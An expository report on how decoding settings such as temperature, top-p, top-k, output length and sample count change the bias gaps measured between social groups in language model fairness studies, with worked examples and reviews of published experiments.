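# Decoding Settings in Language Model Fairness Studies: What Is Reported, What Is Justified, and What Can Be Compared

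## How language models produce text and how fairness is scored from it

Fairness studies of text generation measure whether a language model produces worse text about some social groups than about others. A researcher gives the model openings that mention different groups, collects the continuations, scores each with an automatic classifier and compares the groups' scores. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022) describes this sequence as the standard pipeline. The classifier scores only the text, which depends on both the model and decoding, the separate procedure that turns the model's output probabilities into words. The decoding settings are the method, temperature, top-p, top-k, output length, number of samples and random seed. These settings can change the gap between groups that a study measures.

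### From probabilities to words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model's output at each step is this whole probability distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the model supplies no "best" word and that selecting one is a separate decision. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

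To illustrate the methods, suppose only five words can follow "The woman worked as a", with raw scores of 2.08 for "nurse", 1.79 for "teacher", 1.10 for "lawyer", 0.69 for "cleaner" and 0 for "thief". The exponentials of these scores are 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

Pure sampling draws a word with exactly these probabilities. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities down the list until the total reaches that number. A draw of 0.83 gives "lawyer", because "nurse" and "teacher" together cover the range up to 0.70 and "lawyer" extends it to 0.85. The problem with pure sampling is that a real vocabulary contains thousands of unlikely tokens, whose combined probability Aboulalaâ puts at a few percent per step. At 3%, a 20-token continuation has a 46% chance of containing at least one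 of them, and a 500-token text is almost certain to. Once an unlikely token is drawn, it affects the probabilities of every later token.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "nurse". Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. With a width of two, it keeps "nurse" and "teacher" after the first step. Suppose the most likely next word has probability 0.3 after "nurse" and 0.6 after "teacher". The most likely two-word text starting with "nurse" then has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the most likely one starting with "teacher" has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Beam search returns the "teacher" text, which greedy decoding misses. Every added word lowers the product, so beam search favors short texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common correction, which divides the logarithm of the probability by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and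 1.

Both methods are deterministic, so in principle the same input yields the same output. Both also tend to produce repetitive text when the task is open-ended. In an example from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 Large repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over when run using beam search with a width of 32. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output, but developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, according to Aboulalaâ.

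Temperature keeps the random draw but reshapes the distribution first. The software divides each raw score *z* by a number *T* before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower values favour likely tokens and higher values flatten the distribution, but no temperature above zero removes a token altogether. As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why papers often write greedy decoding as "temperature 0".

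Truncation excludes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and samples from them. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The size of that set varies from step to step. After "The capital of France is" it may hold one or two tokens, while after the first words of a story it may hold hundreds. A fixed *k* lets in implausible tokens in the first case and excludes reasonable ones in the second.

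| Word | Unchanged | Greedy | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 | Top-k, *k* = 3 | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 40% | 100% | 56.1% | 30.0% | 47.1% | 42.1% |
| teacher | 30% | 0 | 31.6% | 26.0% | 35.3% | 31.6% |
| lawyer | 15% | 0 | 7.9% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| cleaner | 10% | 0 | 3.5% | 15.0% | 0 | 10.5% |
| thief | 5% | 0 | 0.9% | 10.6% | 0 | 0 |

Most systems combine these rules, and the order matters. The usual order is temperature, top-k, top-p. With *T* = 2 and *p* = 0.9, the first four words in the example have a combined probability of only 89.4% after the temperature step, so "thief" stays in the pool with a probability of 10.6%. If the software applied top-p first, "thief" would drop out before the temperature step could raise its probability. Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default in the deployed conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

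### The prompt sets

A prompt set is a fixed collection of text openings that mention different social groups. The best-known ones date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers mostly studied models that continued a text rather than chat assistants.

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses ten handwritten templates. Five concern occupation, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", and five concern respect, such as "XYZ was known for". Replacing XYZ with the woman, the man, the Black person, the White person, the gay person or the straight person gives 60 prompts. For each group, the researchers sampled 500 continuations on occupation and 500 on respect. In one GPT-2 continuation the man was a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart, and in another the woman was a prostitute. Matched prompts differ only in the group named, so other differences in wording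 cannot explain a gap between groups. However, 60 artificial prompts cover very little of what people write.

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) objected in *BOLD* that handpicked openings could misrepresent how much bias a model shows on more natural ones. They took 23,679 openings of six to nine words from English Wikipedia, covering 43 groups under profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A religious prompt names the religion ("As a religion, Islam emphasizes the"), whereas gender and race prompts indicate the group only through a person's name ("Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who"). Because the openings come from real articles, their wording is not matched across groups, and an article about one actor differs from an article about another in more than gender. Coverage is also uneven, with 10,195 prompts on professions but only 639 on religion, 12 of them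 on Hinduism. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still treats BOLD as a benchmark for open-ended generation, but warns that it is limited to English and depends on Wikipedia.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale, and used the first half of each as a prompt. The set measures how toxic a model's text becomes. Its prompts do not systematically name groups, so a researcher who wants to compare groups has to sort the prompts by group first.

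### The settings that are easily forgotten

Temperature and top-p are the settings people think of. Several others shape the scored text just as directly.

A maximum output length and a stopping rule determine where a continuation ends. Gehman and colleagues generated at most 20 tokens and cut the text earlier if the model produced its end marker. Holtzman and colleagues allowed up to 200. Sheng and colleagues generated each sample and then cut it to at most one sentence, so the length limit set in the software and the length of the scored text may differ.

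A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (2019), which also introduced a language model of the same name, proposed dividing those scores by around 1.2. If "nurse" had already appeared in the example above, its score would fall from 2.08 to 1.73 and its probability from 40% to 32%. Dhamala and colleagues used a penalty of 1.2 for the CTRL model in their BOLD experiments and list none for GPT-2. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent frontier chat models largely no longer need one, so the setting matters most for reading older work.

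The number of samples per prompt varies widely. Akyürek and colleagues drew 20, Gehman and colleagues 25, and Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, drew 100. More samples make an average score less noisy. But Gehman and colleagues report the highest toxicity among the 25 continuations and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which was 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Here the number of samples is part of the metric, because an additional sample can raise the maximum but not lower it.

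The seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the sequence of random numbers. A different seed gives a different sample from the same distribution. Publishing the seed does not guarantee the same text in all software, because there is more than one way to draw a word. Besides the running total described above, Aboulalaâ explains a method that adds random noise to every score and picks the word with the highest result. Both methods give each word the same probability, but they use the random numbers differently, so the same seed can produce different texts.

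Finally, the classifier may score the prompt together with the continuation, or the continuation alone. Akyürek and colleagues scored both together because half a sentence is unlike classifiers' training data. But this puts the name of the group in the scored text, and toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity. Gehman and colleagues give "I'm a gay man" as an example. To keep the classifier's bias out of the result, Dhamala and colleagues replaced names in the BOLD prompts with "Person" and group terms with "XYZ" before scoring. These are scoring choices rather than decoding settings, but readers need to know them to interpret the score.

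### Toxicity, sentiment and regard

A bias metric is a score for generated text that researchers compare across groups. Three are common.

Toxicity is the degree to which a text is rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective API, the commercial classifier that Gehman and colleagues used, is based on roughly this definition. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that a text is toxic, with 0.5 as the threshold. In BOLD, which uses a different classifier, a continuation describing a person as "just the 'dumb blonde'" counts as toxic.

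Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of the text as a whole. The usual tool for measuring it is VADER, which combines a list of rated words with rules about context and returns a score from −1 to 1. Text can be negative without showing prejudice against anyone. The BOLD guidelines for human raters, for example, list "Person died of lung cancer" as negative. Researchers also have to choose the score at which text starts to count as negative. Dhamala and colleagues used VADER in both BOLD and the 2022 study, but set this threshold at −0.5 in the first and −0.25 in the second.

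Regard is how favourably a text portrays the group it mentions. Sheng and colleagues introduced it because sentiment misses social judgement. Two sentiment analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, though the sentence lowers the reader's opinion of XYZ. A sentence can also be negative in sentiment but positive in regard, such as "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone". Of the three measures, regard comes closest to what fairness researchers want to measure, but Sheng and colleagues trained its classifier on only 212 labelled texts, and it reached an accuracy of just under 80%.

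The other classifiers also make mistakes. When crowd workers labelled a sample of the BOLD texts, their labels correlated with the classifiers' labels at 0.58 for toxicity and 0.52 for sentiment. The toxicity classifier flagged only 67% of the texts that the workers had labelled toxic.

The last step is to compare the groups' scores. In BOLD, GPT-2 produced text with negative regard for 27.9% of the male prompts and 33.0% of the female prompts, using top-k 40 and top-p 0.95. Each percentage is a level, the average score of one group. The gap between two levels can be given as a difference, here 5.1 percentage points, or as a ratio, here 1.18. When levels are low, the same gap can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. Pooled over all the text sources in BOLD, 0.297% of the texts from African American prompts were toxic, against 0.077% of those from Asian American prompts, a difference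 of 0.22 percentage points but a ratio of almost 4.

Some metrics reduce all inequality between groups to one number, ideally zero, instead of comparing the groups in pairs. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) call these absolute metrics in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* and caution that a single value could hide historical inequalities.

### Tests that involve no sampled text

Some fairness tests do not depend on decoding. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets from 2020, contain complete sentences that people wrote. StereoSet has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a neutral version of each statement, and CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. Researchers count how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version. Since the model generates no text, there is no temperature, top-p, length limit or seed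 to report.

The exemption covers only tests that read the probabilities directly. If a researcher gives a chat model the same sentences and asks which one it prefers, the answer is generated text, so the decoding settings apply.

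## Why the measured gap between groups depends on the decoding settings

A group's level is an average over the prompts that mention the group and over the texts the model could write after each prompt. The decoding settings determine how likely each of those texts is, so they are part of the definition. For a model *m*, settings *d* and a group *g*, the level is

$$L(m,d,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m_d(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

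where *x* is a prompt about the group, *y* is a continuation sampled under the settings *d*, and *s*(*y*) is the score the classifier gives it. The gap between groups A and B is the difference *L*(*m*, *d*, A) − *L*(*m*, *d*, B) or the ratio of the two levels. Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, follow this definition closely. They record a separate score for every combination of prompt, model and decoding setting, namely the share of 150 continuations that the classifier flags.

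The formula has a value only once *d* is fixed, so "the model's gap" is not a single number. This matters because switching between reasonable settings can change which group fares worse, as a small example shows.

### A gap that changes sign

Suppose the next word after a prompt about group A is either one negative word, with a probability of 40%, or one of six neutral words, with a probability of 10% each. After a prompt about group B, one neutral word has a probability of 40% and six negative words have 10% each. At temperature 1, 40% of the texts about A and 60% of the texts about B are negative. Greedy decoding always picks the 40% word, so all of the texts about A are negative and none of the texts about B are.

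Dividing the raw scores by *T* is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling, the form that *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses. The negative rate for A is therefore

$$L_A(T) = \frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 6 \times 0.1^{1/T}} = \frac{4^{1/T}}{4^{1/T} + 6}$$

and the rate for B is 6 / (4^(1/*T*) + 6). The two are equal when 4^(1/*T*) = 6, which gives *T* = ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77.

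| Temperature | Negative, group A | Negative, group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 27.3% | −45.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.7% | 45.3% | −9.4 |
| 0.77 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| 2.0 | 25% | 75% | +50 |

A researcher who samples at temperature 0.7 finds that the model treats A worse, while one who samples at 1.0 finds that it treats B worse, and neither has made a mistake. Top-k sampling can also reverse the order. At temperature 1, top-k sampling keeps the word with 40% probability and *k* − 1 of the others, so the groups are level at *k* = 5 and A is worse off at any smaller *k*.

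If there is one likely word of probability *p* and *n* less likely words of probability *q* each, the crossing point is ln(*p*/*q*) / ln *n*. It is below 1 only if *n* is larger than *p*/*q*, which means that the less likely words have a higher total probability than the likely one. With three less likely words instead of six, the crossing point would be 1.26, and A would be worse off at every temperature up to 1.

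For a single prompt, the reversal also needs more than two possible words. As Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, temperature raises the odds between two options to the power 1/*T*. If each group had only one negative and one neutral word, the group with the higher odds of the negative word would still have higher odds at every temperature above zero. But the reversal can happen with two words when results are averaged over several prompts. Suppose group A has three prompts, each with a 40% chance of a negative word, and group B has one prompt with a 60% chance and two with 20%. At temperature 1, A averages 40% negative words and B averages 33%. Under greedy decoding, A falls to 0% and B stays at 33%.

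### Whether negative text is at the peak or in the tail

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. The measured negativity for a group therefore rises if the most likely words about that group are negative, and falls if the negative words are in the tail, among the many words that are each unlikely. The gap between two groups depends on where the negative words are in both distributions.

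A model's strong preference for one answer can persist at high temperatures. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o always gave its most likely answer at temperature 0, and when asked to pick a digit, 7 still dominated its answers at temperature 1.5.

Two 2022 studies of GPT-2-era models found opposite effects of raising the temperature. Dhamala and colleagues found more negative text and a growing share of negative words as they raised temperature, top-p or top-k, which suggests that the negative words were in the tail of the distribution. Das and Balke found that toxicity and negative sentiment mostly fell as they raised the temperature. They attribute this to biased words being near the peak, so that flatter distributions let in more neutral ones. Their beam search results fit this explanation. Beam search looks for the most likely text, and with a width above 20 it made GPT-2's texts more toxic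 than any top-k or top-p setting they tried. They call this a "bias likelihood trap". The two studies also used different groups, text lengths and toxicity or regard classifiers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In newer work, measured bias still rises with temperature in some tests and falls in others. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on Nepali social norms, average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 between temperature 0 and 1. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that the rate of biased code from Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.51 to 0.43 over the same range.

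Lowering the temperature favors the most likely next word at each step, which does not always favor the most likely whole texts. Suppose a text starts with X (60%) or Y (40%). X has ten equally likely continuations and Y has only one, so each X text has a probability of 6% and the Y text has 40%. Sampling each word at temperature 0.5 squares the odds of the first word and raises the share of X texts from 60% to 69%. Applying the same temperature to whole texts would cut that share to 18%, but no one can compute this exactly for a real model because it requires a sum over all possible texts. A list of a model's most likely texts is therefore a poor guide to how a low temperature will change the gap between groups.

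### Levels can rise while the gap shrinks

When Dhamala and colleagues raised the temperature for GPT-2, negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap fell from 11.0 points to 4.8 because negative regard rose more for women, who had started with the lower rate. A study that published only the gap would make the higher temperature look fairer, although the model wrote more negative text about both groups.

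There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. As the temperature grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely after every prompt. The text no longer depends on the group, so the gap disappears, and so does any meaning. Temperatures below 1 are far from this limit, and a gap can widen before it closes, as the two-group example does above 0.77. (There the gap never closes again, because the two groups have different word lists. A real model has one vocabulary for both.)

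Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one continuation, so a group's level of negativity is the share of its prompts whose continuation counts as negative. With the ten templates per group that Sheng and colleagues wrote, this level can only be a multiple of 10%, and a tiny change in one token's probability can change a continuation and move the level by ten percentage points.

### Differences, ratios and small denominators

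The choice between a difference and a ratio matters more when the settings change, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a higher temperature raises toxicity from 2% to 6% for one group and from 1% to 4% for another. The difference grows from 1 percentage point to 2, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The difference grows if the worse-off group's toxicity rises by more percentage points than the other group's, but the ratio grows only if it rises by a larger proportion.

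Health researchers have studied this problem for longer. In the United States, the difference in infant mortality between Black and White babies fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1988, while the ratio rose from 1.64 to 2.07. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), who cite this case in *Measuring health disparities*, also calculated how often the difference and the ratio move in the same direction when both groups' rates rise by random amounts. They did so 97% of the time when the rates started at 20% and 19%, but only 50% of the time when the rates started at 20% and 0.1%.

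*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes a related pattern in which the ratio between two groups' rates tends to be larger when the outcome is rarer. In Scanlan's example, 20% of one group and 37% of another fail a test, a ratio of 1.85. Lowering the pass mark cuts the failure rates to 5% and about 13%. The ratio rises to 2.60 and the difference falls from 17 percentage points to about 8, although nobody's ability has changed. A decoding setting that makes toxic text rarer for every group can likewise raise the ratio while reducing the difference.

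A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Using GPT-2 and the BOLD prompts, Akyürek and colleagues found that text about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text about Hinduism when they generated 10 tokens, but only 3.8 times as toxic with 40 tokens. The denominator is an average of 240 scores, from 20 continuations of each of the 12 prompts on Hinduism. Suppose the averages were 0.018 for Sikhism and 0.001 for Hinduism. If one of the 240 Hinduism texts then scored 0.9, the Hinduism average would rise to about 0.0047 and the ratio would drop to 3.8, so a single text could account for the whole change. Publishing both averages next to the ratio would let readers see when the denominator is this small.

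### Worst-of-n metrics grow with the number of samples

Some metrics, such as the two that Gehman and colleagues report, depend only on the worst of *n* samples. If each continuation has a probability *p* of being toxic, the chance that at least one of *n* is toxic is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), to estimate the risk that a deployed model misbehaves at least once over many different queries.

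The number of samples affects the gap as well as the levels. Here are two groups whose continuations are toxic 1% and 2% of the time:

| Samples per prompt | At least one toxic, group 1 | At least one toxic, group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points | 2.00 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 39.7% | 17.4 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 | 1.37 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 | 1.01 |

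The difference grows and then vanishes, while the ratio falls steadily towards 1. All four rows describe the same model at the same temperature.

Expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the most toxic text among *n*, also rises with *n*. Gehman and colleagues measured 0.44 for 25 unprompted GPT-2 texts and 0.65 for 100. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced a multilingual chat model, uses both metrics and warns that they increase with the number of samples. Neither metric rises under greedy decoding, because it produces the same text every time.

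The measured gap also depends on how many of the samples a study counts. Akyürek and colleagues compared toxicity for Hispanic and Latino Americans with toxicity for European Americans. The ratio was 1.32 when they counted only the most toxic of the 20 continuations per prompt and 1.05 when they counted the ten most toxic.

### Does temperature only add noise?

One could object that a model has a true gap and that temperature only adds noise to measurements of it. Yin and Huang (2025) come close to this view in *DIF*. They gave eight models 1,000 multiple-choice math problems, told each model to act as, for example, an Asian American or a female American assistant, and scored how much its accuracy changed with the persona. Across five temperatures, they saw "a substantial amount of noise" and no clear pattern. They concluded that temperature might not have much impact on implicit bias, but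 called for more research.

Some effects are small. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a test of bias in video game characters, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved the fairness score of DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most about 5%. Che and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations, and the share of female protagonists rose only from 78.6% at temperature 1 to 81.7% under greedy decoding. This pooled share can hide opposite changes in different occupations, but it is still evidence that temperature does not always matter much.

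But even a small change in the expected score differs from noise, because it does not average out as the number of samples grows. In the two-group example, a million samples at each temperature would only confirm that B minus A is −9.4 points at 0.7 and +20 points at 1.0.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out when changing the temperature changes the expected score. If a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score is 1/2. Greedy decoding turns every chance above 1/2 into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure, which leaves the average at 1/2. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 under greedy decoding. The same arithmetic applies to the chance that a prompt produces negative text. If prompts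 about one group have the first spread and prompts about another have the second, the gap between the groups is 16.7 points at temperature 1 and 25 points under greedy decoding. The expected score stays the same only in special cases such as the symmetric one.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the expected score changes with temperature, though for problem solving rather than fairness. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, enough to average out most of the noise. As temperature rose, the chance of success on a given question either started at 1 under greedy decoding and declined, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. The differences between temperatures were therefore not just noise around a fixed value.

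Yin and Huang's results also look less like pure noise. Their score is 100 × (1 − √*b*), where *b* is the average relative difference between accuracy with a persona and baseline accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 76.9 at temperature 0.2 and 53.5 at 0.6, corresponding to average differences of about 5% and 22%. The model solved about 300 of the 1,000 problems under greedy decoding. At that accuracy, chance alone would produce differences of roughly 5%, so it could explain the first figure but is unlikely to explain the second. For Gemma, the score stayed between 89.4 and 91.9 throughout.

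Temperature 1 without truncation is a sensible reference point because it samples from exactly the distribution the model computes. But it is still a choice of *d*, and the gap it gives is not the true gap for every purpose. People who use a deployed system read text produced with that system's settings, which often include top-p.

The reference point also doesn't carry over to every kind of model. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in varying order. The default sampler of one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the ones with the highest probabilities, so it tends to discard a less likely pronoun and draw again. Che and colleagues found that LLaDA itself gave a 66% probability to a female protagonist in a story about a manager, but only 21% of the stories generated with this sampler had one. Across the 60 occupations,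 raising the temperature to as high as 1.3 did not remove the distortion. For these models, *d* has to include the rule for choosing which words to keep.

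## What experiments have found when only the settings change

To isolate the effect of decoding, researchers keep the model, prompts and scoring fixed and change only the settings. The first such experiments, in 2021 and 2022, mostly used GPT-2 and similar models that continue a text. Those models are now outdated, but the experiments exposed problems with the metrics that also affect tests of today's chat models. The tests of chat models cover fewer settings, and most of the effects they report are smaller.

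### When varied text looks like biased text

In 2021, Sheng and colleagues compared four decoding methods on GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, models with 110 to 117 million parameters. They tested one configuration of each method: beam search with a width of 16, greedy decoding, top-k sampling with *k* = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, and top-p sampling with *p* = 0.95.

One of their metrics, individual fairness, compares the sentiment of texts whose prompts differ in a single detail, such as the country in "People from Syria are". It is the average distance between the texts' sentiment scores, so zero means no difference. The researchers also counted distinct words as a rough measure of diversity.

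| Model | Measure | Beam search | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Individual fairness | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| GPT | Distinct words | 349 | 440 | 1,235 | 2,074 |
| GPT-2 | Individual fairness | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | Distinct words | 845 | 880 | 2,117 | 3,443 |
| XLNet | Individual fairness | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | Distinct words | 217 | 537 | 1,685 | 2,991 |

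Top-p sampling looks two to four times as biased as beam search on this metric. But the fairness scores rise with the number of distinct words, and Sheng and colleagues concluded that diversity can be a confounder.

The reason is that they generated only one text per prompt, so the distance between two prompts is the difference between two scores. Suppose a model treats two countries identically, and a text about either one has a sentiment score of 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. Two random texts then differ by 0.3 on average, even though the model has no bias. Greedy decoding would produce the same text for both countries, so the distance would be zero. Sampling many texts per prompt would shrink the false distance.

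Beam search also does well on this metric because its texts contain so little. The metric measures only differences between groups, so it cannot distinguish a fair text from an empty one. XLNet, for example, continued "The Black person was known for" with the single word "their".

The regard results are less vulnerable because they come from 1,000 texts per group. Greedy decoding and beam search had only ten texts per group, too few to report. The table gives the share of texts with negative regard.

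| Model | Groups | Top-k | Top-p | Gap, top-k | Gap, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Black / White | 33% / 22% | 35% / 30% | 11 points | 5 points |
| GPT-2 | Black / White | 35% / 24% | 46% / 36% | 11 | 10 |
| XLNet | Black / White | 23% / 14% | 35% / 29% | 9 | 6 |
| GPT | Gay / straight | 31% / 22% | 38% / 29% | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-2 | Gay / straight | 53% / 18% | 53% / 31% | 35 | 22 |
| XLNet | Gay / straight | 50% / 21% | 43% / 26% | 29 | 17 |

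Top-p sampling usually produced more negative text than top-k sampling but a smaller gap between groups. For GPT-2, the gap narrowed only because negative regard for straight people rose from 18% to 31%, while negative regard for gay people stayed at 53%. It is unclear from these figures whether the truncation rule caused the difference, because only the top-k runs used a temperature of 0.7.

Another comparison changed little across decoding methods. Sheng and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair in African American English and the other in a variety closer to that of White Americans. For every model and decoding method, the shares of negative continuations for the two varieties differed by at most four percentage points.

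### How far the results move in a sweep

Testing only one value per method reveals little about the method as a whole. In 2022, Dhamala and colleagues tested nine values of top-p (0.1 to 0.9), six temperatures (0.4 to 0.9) and ten values of top-k (10 to 2,000). They used two models, the small version of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with an architecture similar to GPT-3's. Their prompts were the 2019 templates, extended to 11 groups, and the gender prompts from BOLD. They generated 100 texts per prompt for each setting and cut each text to one sentence.

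When only top-k changed, the share of GPT-2's texts showing negative regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. The range was 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians and 17.6% to 31.8% for straight people. With ten templates per group, each percentage comes from 1,000 texts and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain ranges this wide. Other results barely changed. The standard deviation across top-k values ranged from 0.03 to 7.32, depending on the group and metric.

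The settings also changed which group was favored. Under top-p sampling, GPT-2's text had more positive sentiment for Christians than for Muslims up to about *p* = 0.65, and the reverse above it. With GPT-Neo, the favored group switched between Black and White people at about *k* = 250. The two groups' scores change at different rates as the setting changes, so their curves cross at these points. The gap is small near the crossing, and the text does not change abruptly there.

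Gaps between groups mostly narrowed as the settings rose. Raising top-p increased GPT-Neo's negative regard from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists, which cut the gap from 23.4 points to 10.6. The gap between men and women also narrowed when the temperature rose. As in the 2021 results, scores worsened more for the group that started with better scores.

Higher settings also produce more garbled text, which classifiers might label as negative. To test this, Dhamala and colleagues randomly swapped words in 1,489 well-written sentences. Negative regard fell slightly, from 23.9% to 21.7% at the heaviest level of swapping, so scrambled word order, at least, would hide part of the increase rather than cause it.

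They also asked crowd workers to rate the quality of 150 texts per setting, and found no consistent link between quality and negativity. Diversity, however, had a correlation above 0.83 with negative sentiment and regard for every decoding method. With enough tuning, all three methods could reach about the same combination of quality, diversity and negativity, so none was inherently the fairest.

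### Output length and temperature together

Akyürek and colleagues studied output length, which Dhamala and colleagues held constant. They drew 20 GPT-2 continuations per prompt and divided the average toxicity of text about women by that of text about men. They did this for BOLD and for HONEST, a set of simple templates such as "The woman is the most".

| New tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
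| BOLD | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| HONEST | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With BOLD, toxicity was almost equal at a length of 10 tokens but differed by 43% at 50. There was no clear trend with HONEST. The sentiment ratio for BOLD barely changed with length, so the effect of length depends on the metric as well as the prompts.

The effect of temperature also depended on length. With 10 new tokens on BOLD, text about women was more toxic than text about men at temperature 1.0, but less toxic at 0.6. This reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a ratio of 1.07 is so close to equality that a small change can reverse it, and a few highly toxic texts can shift an average toxicity score.

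Greedy decoding gave much higher ratios than sampling. But it gives one text per prompt instead of 20, so each unusual text has far more weight. In a separate beam search test on HONEST, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on beam width and output length.

### Does more randomness make text more or less negative?

In 2022 studies, Dhamala and colleagues found more negative text at higher temperatures, while Das and Balke mostly found less. The studies are more alike than these opposite results suggest.

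| | Dhamala and colleagues | Das and Balke |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-2 large, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, three GPT-3 models |
| Prompts | 2019 templates for 11 groups; BOLD gender prompts | Templates of the 2019 type for Black and White people |
| Texts per prompt | 100 | 150 |
| Scored text | One sentence | 50 tokens |
| Sentiment | VADER, −0.25 or lower | VADER, negative score of 0.5 or higher |
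| Other metric | Regard | Toxicity |
| Temperatures | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9, always combined with top-p or top-k |
| As temperature rises | Negative text increases | Negative text mostly decreases |

Das and Balke summarize their results as rank correlations, where −1 means that the score fell at every step up in temperature and +1 means that it rose at every step. Their tables contain 168 correlations between temperature and either toxicity or negative sentiment, and 159 of them are negative. That is a strong pattern, but a rank correlation gives the direction of a change and not its size, so a fall from 41% to 40% in tiny steps would also score −1. Toxicity or negative sentiment can also fall for both groups without the gap between them changing.

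Some of the p-values are also inconsistent. For negative sentiment in texts about Black people, one table pairs a correlation of −0.01 with a p-value of 0.03 and a correlation of −0.29 with a p-value of 0.49. If both come from the same eight temperatures, the weaker correlation cannot have the lower p-value. The signs of the correlations are therefore safer evidence than the significance tests.

Das and Balke dismiss the significant positive correlations as artifacts of random generation, but at least one case deserves more attention. For GPT-2 large with top-p fixed at 0.3, prompts about respect for Black people gave correlations of +0.83 for toxicity and +0.80 for negative sentiment. The two results agree, but they are not independent because both come from the same texts.

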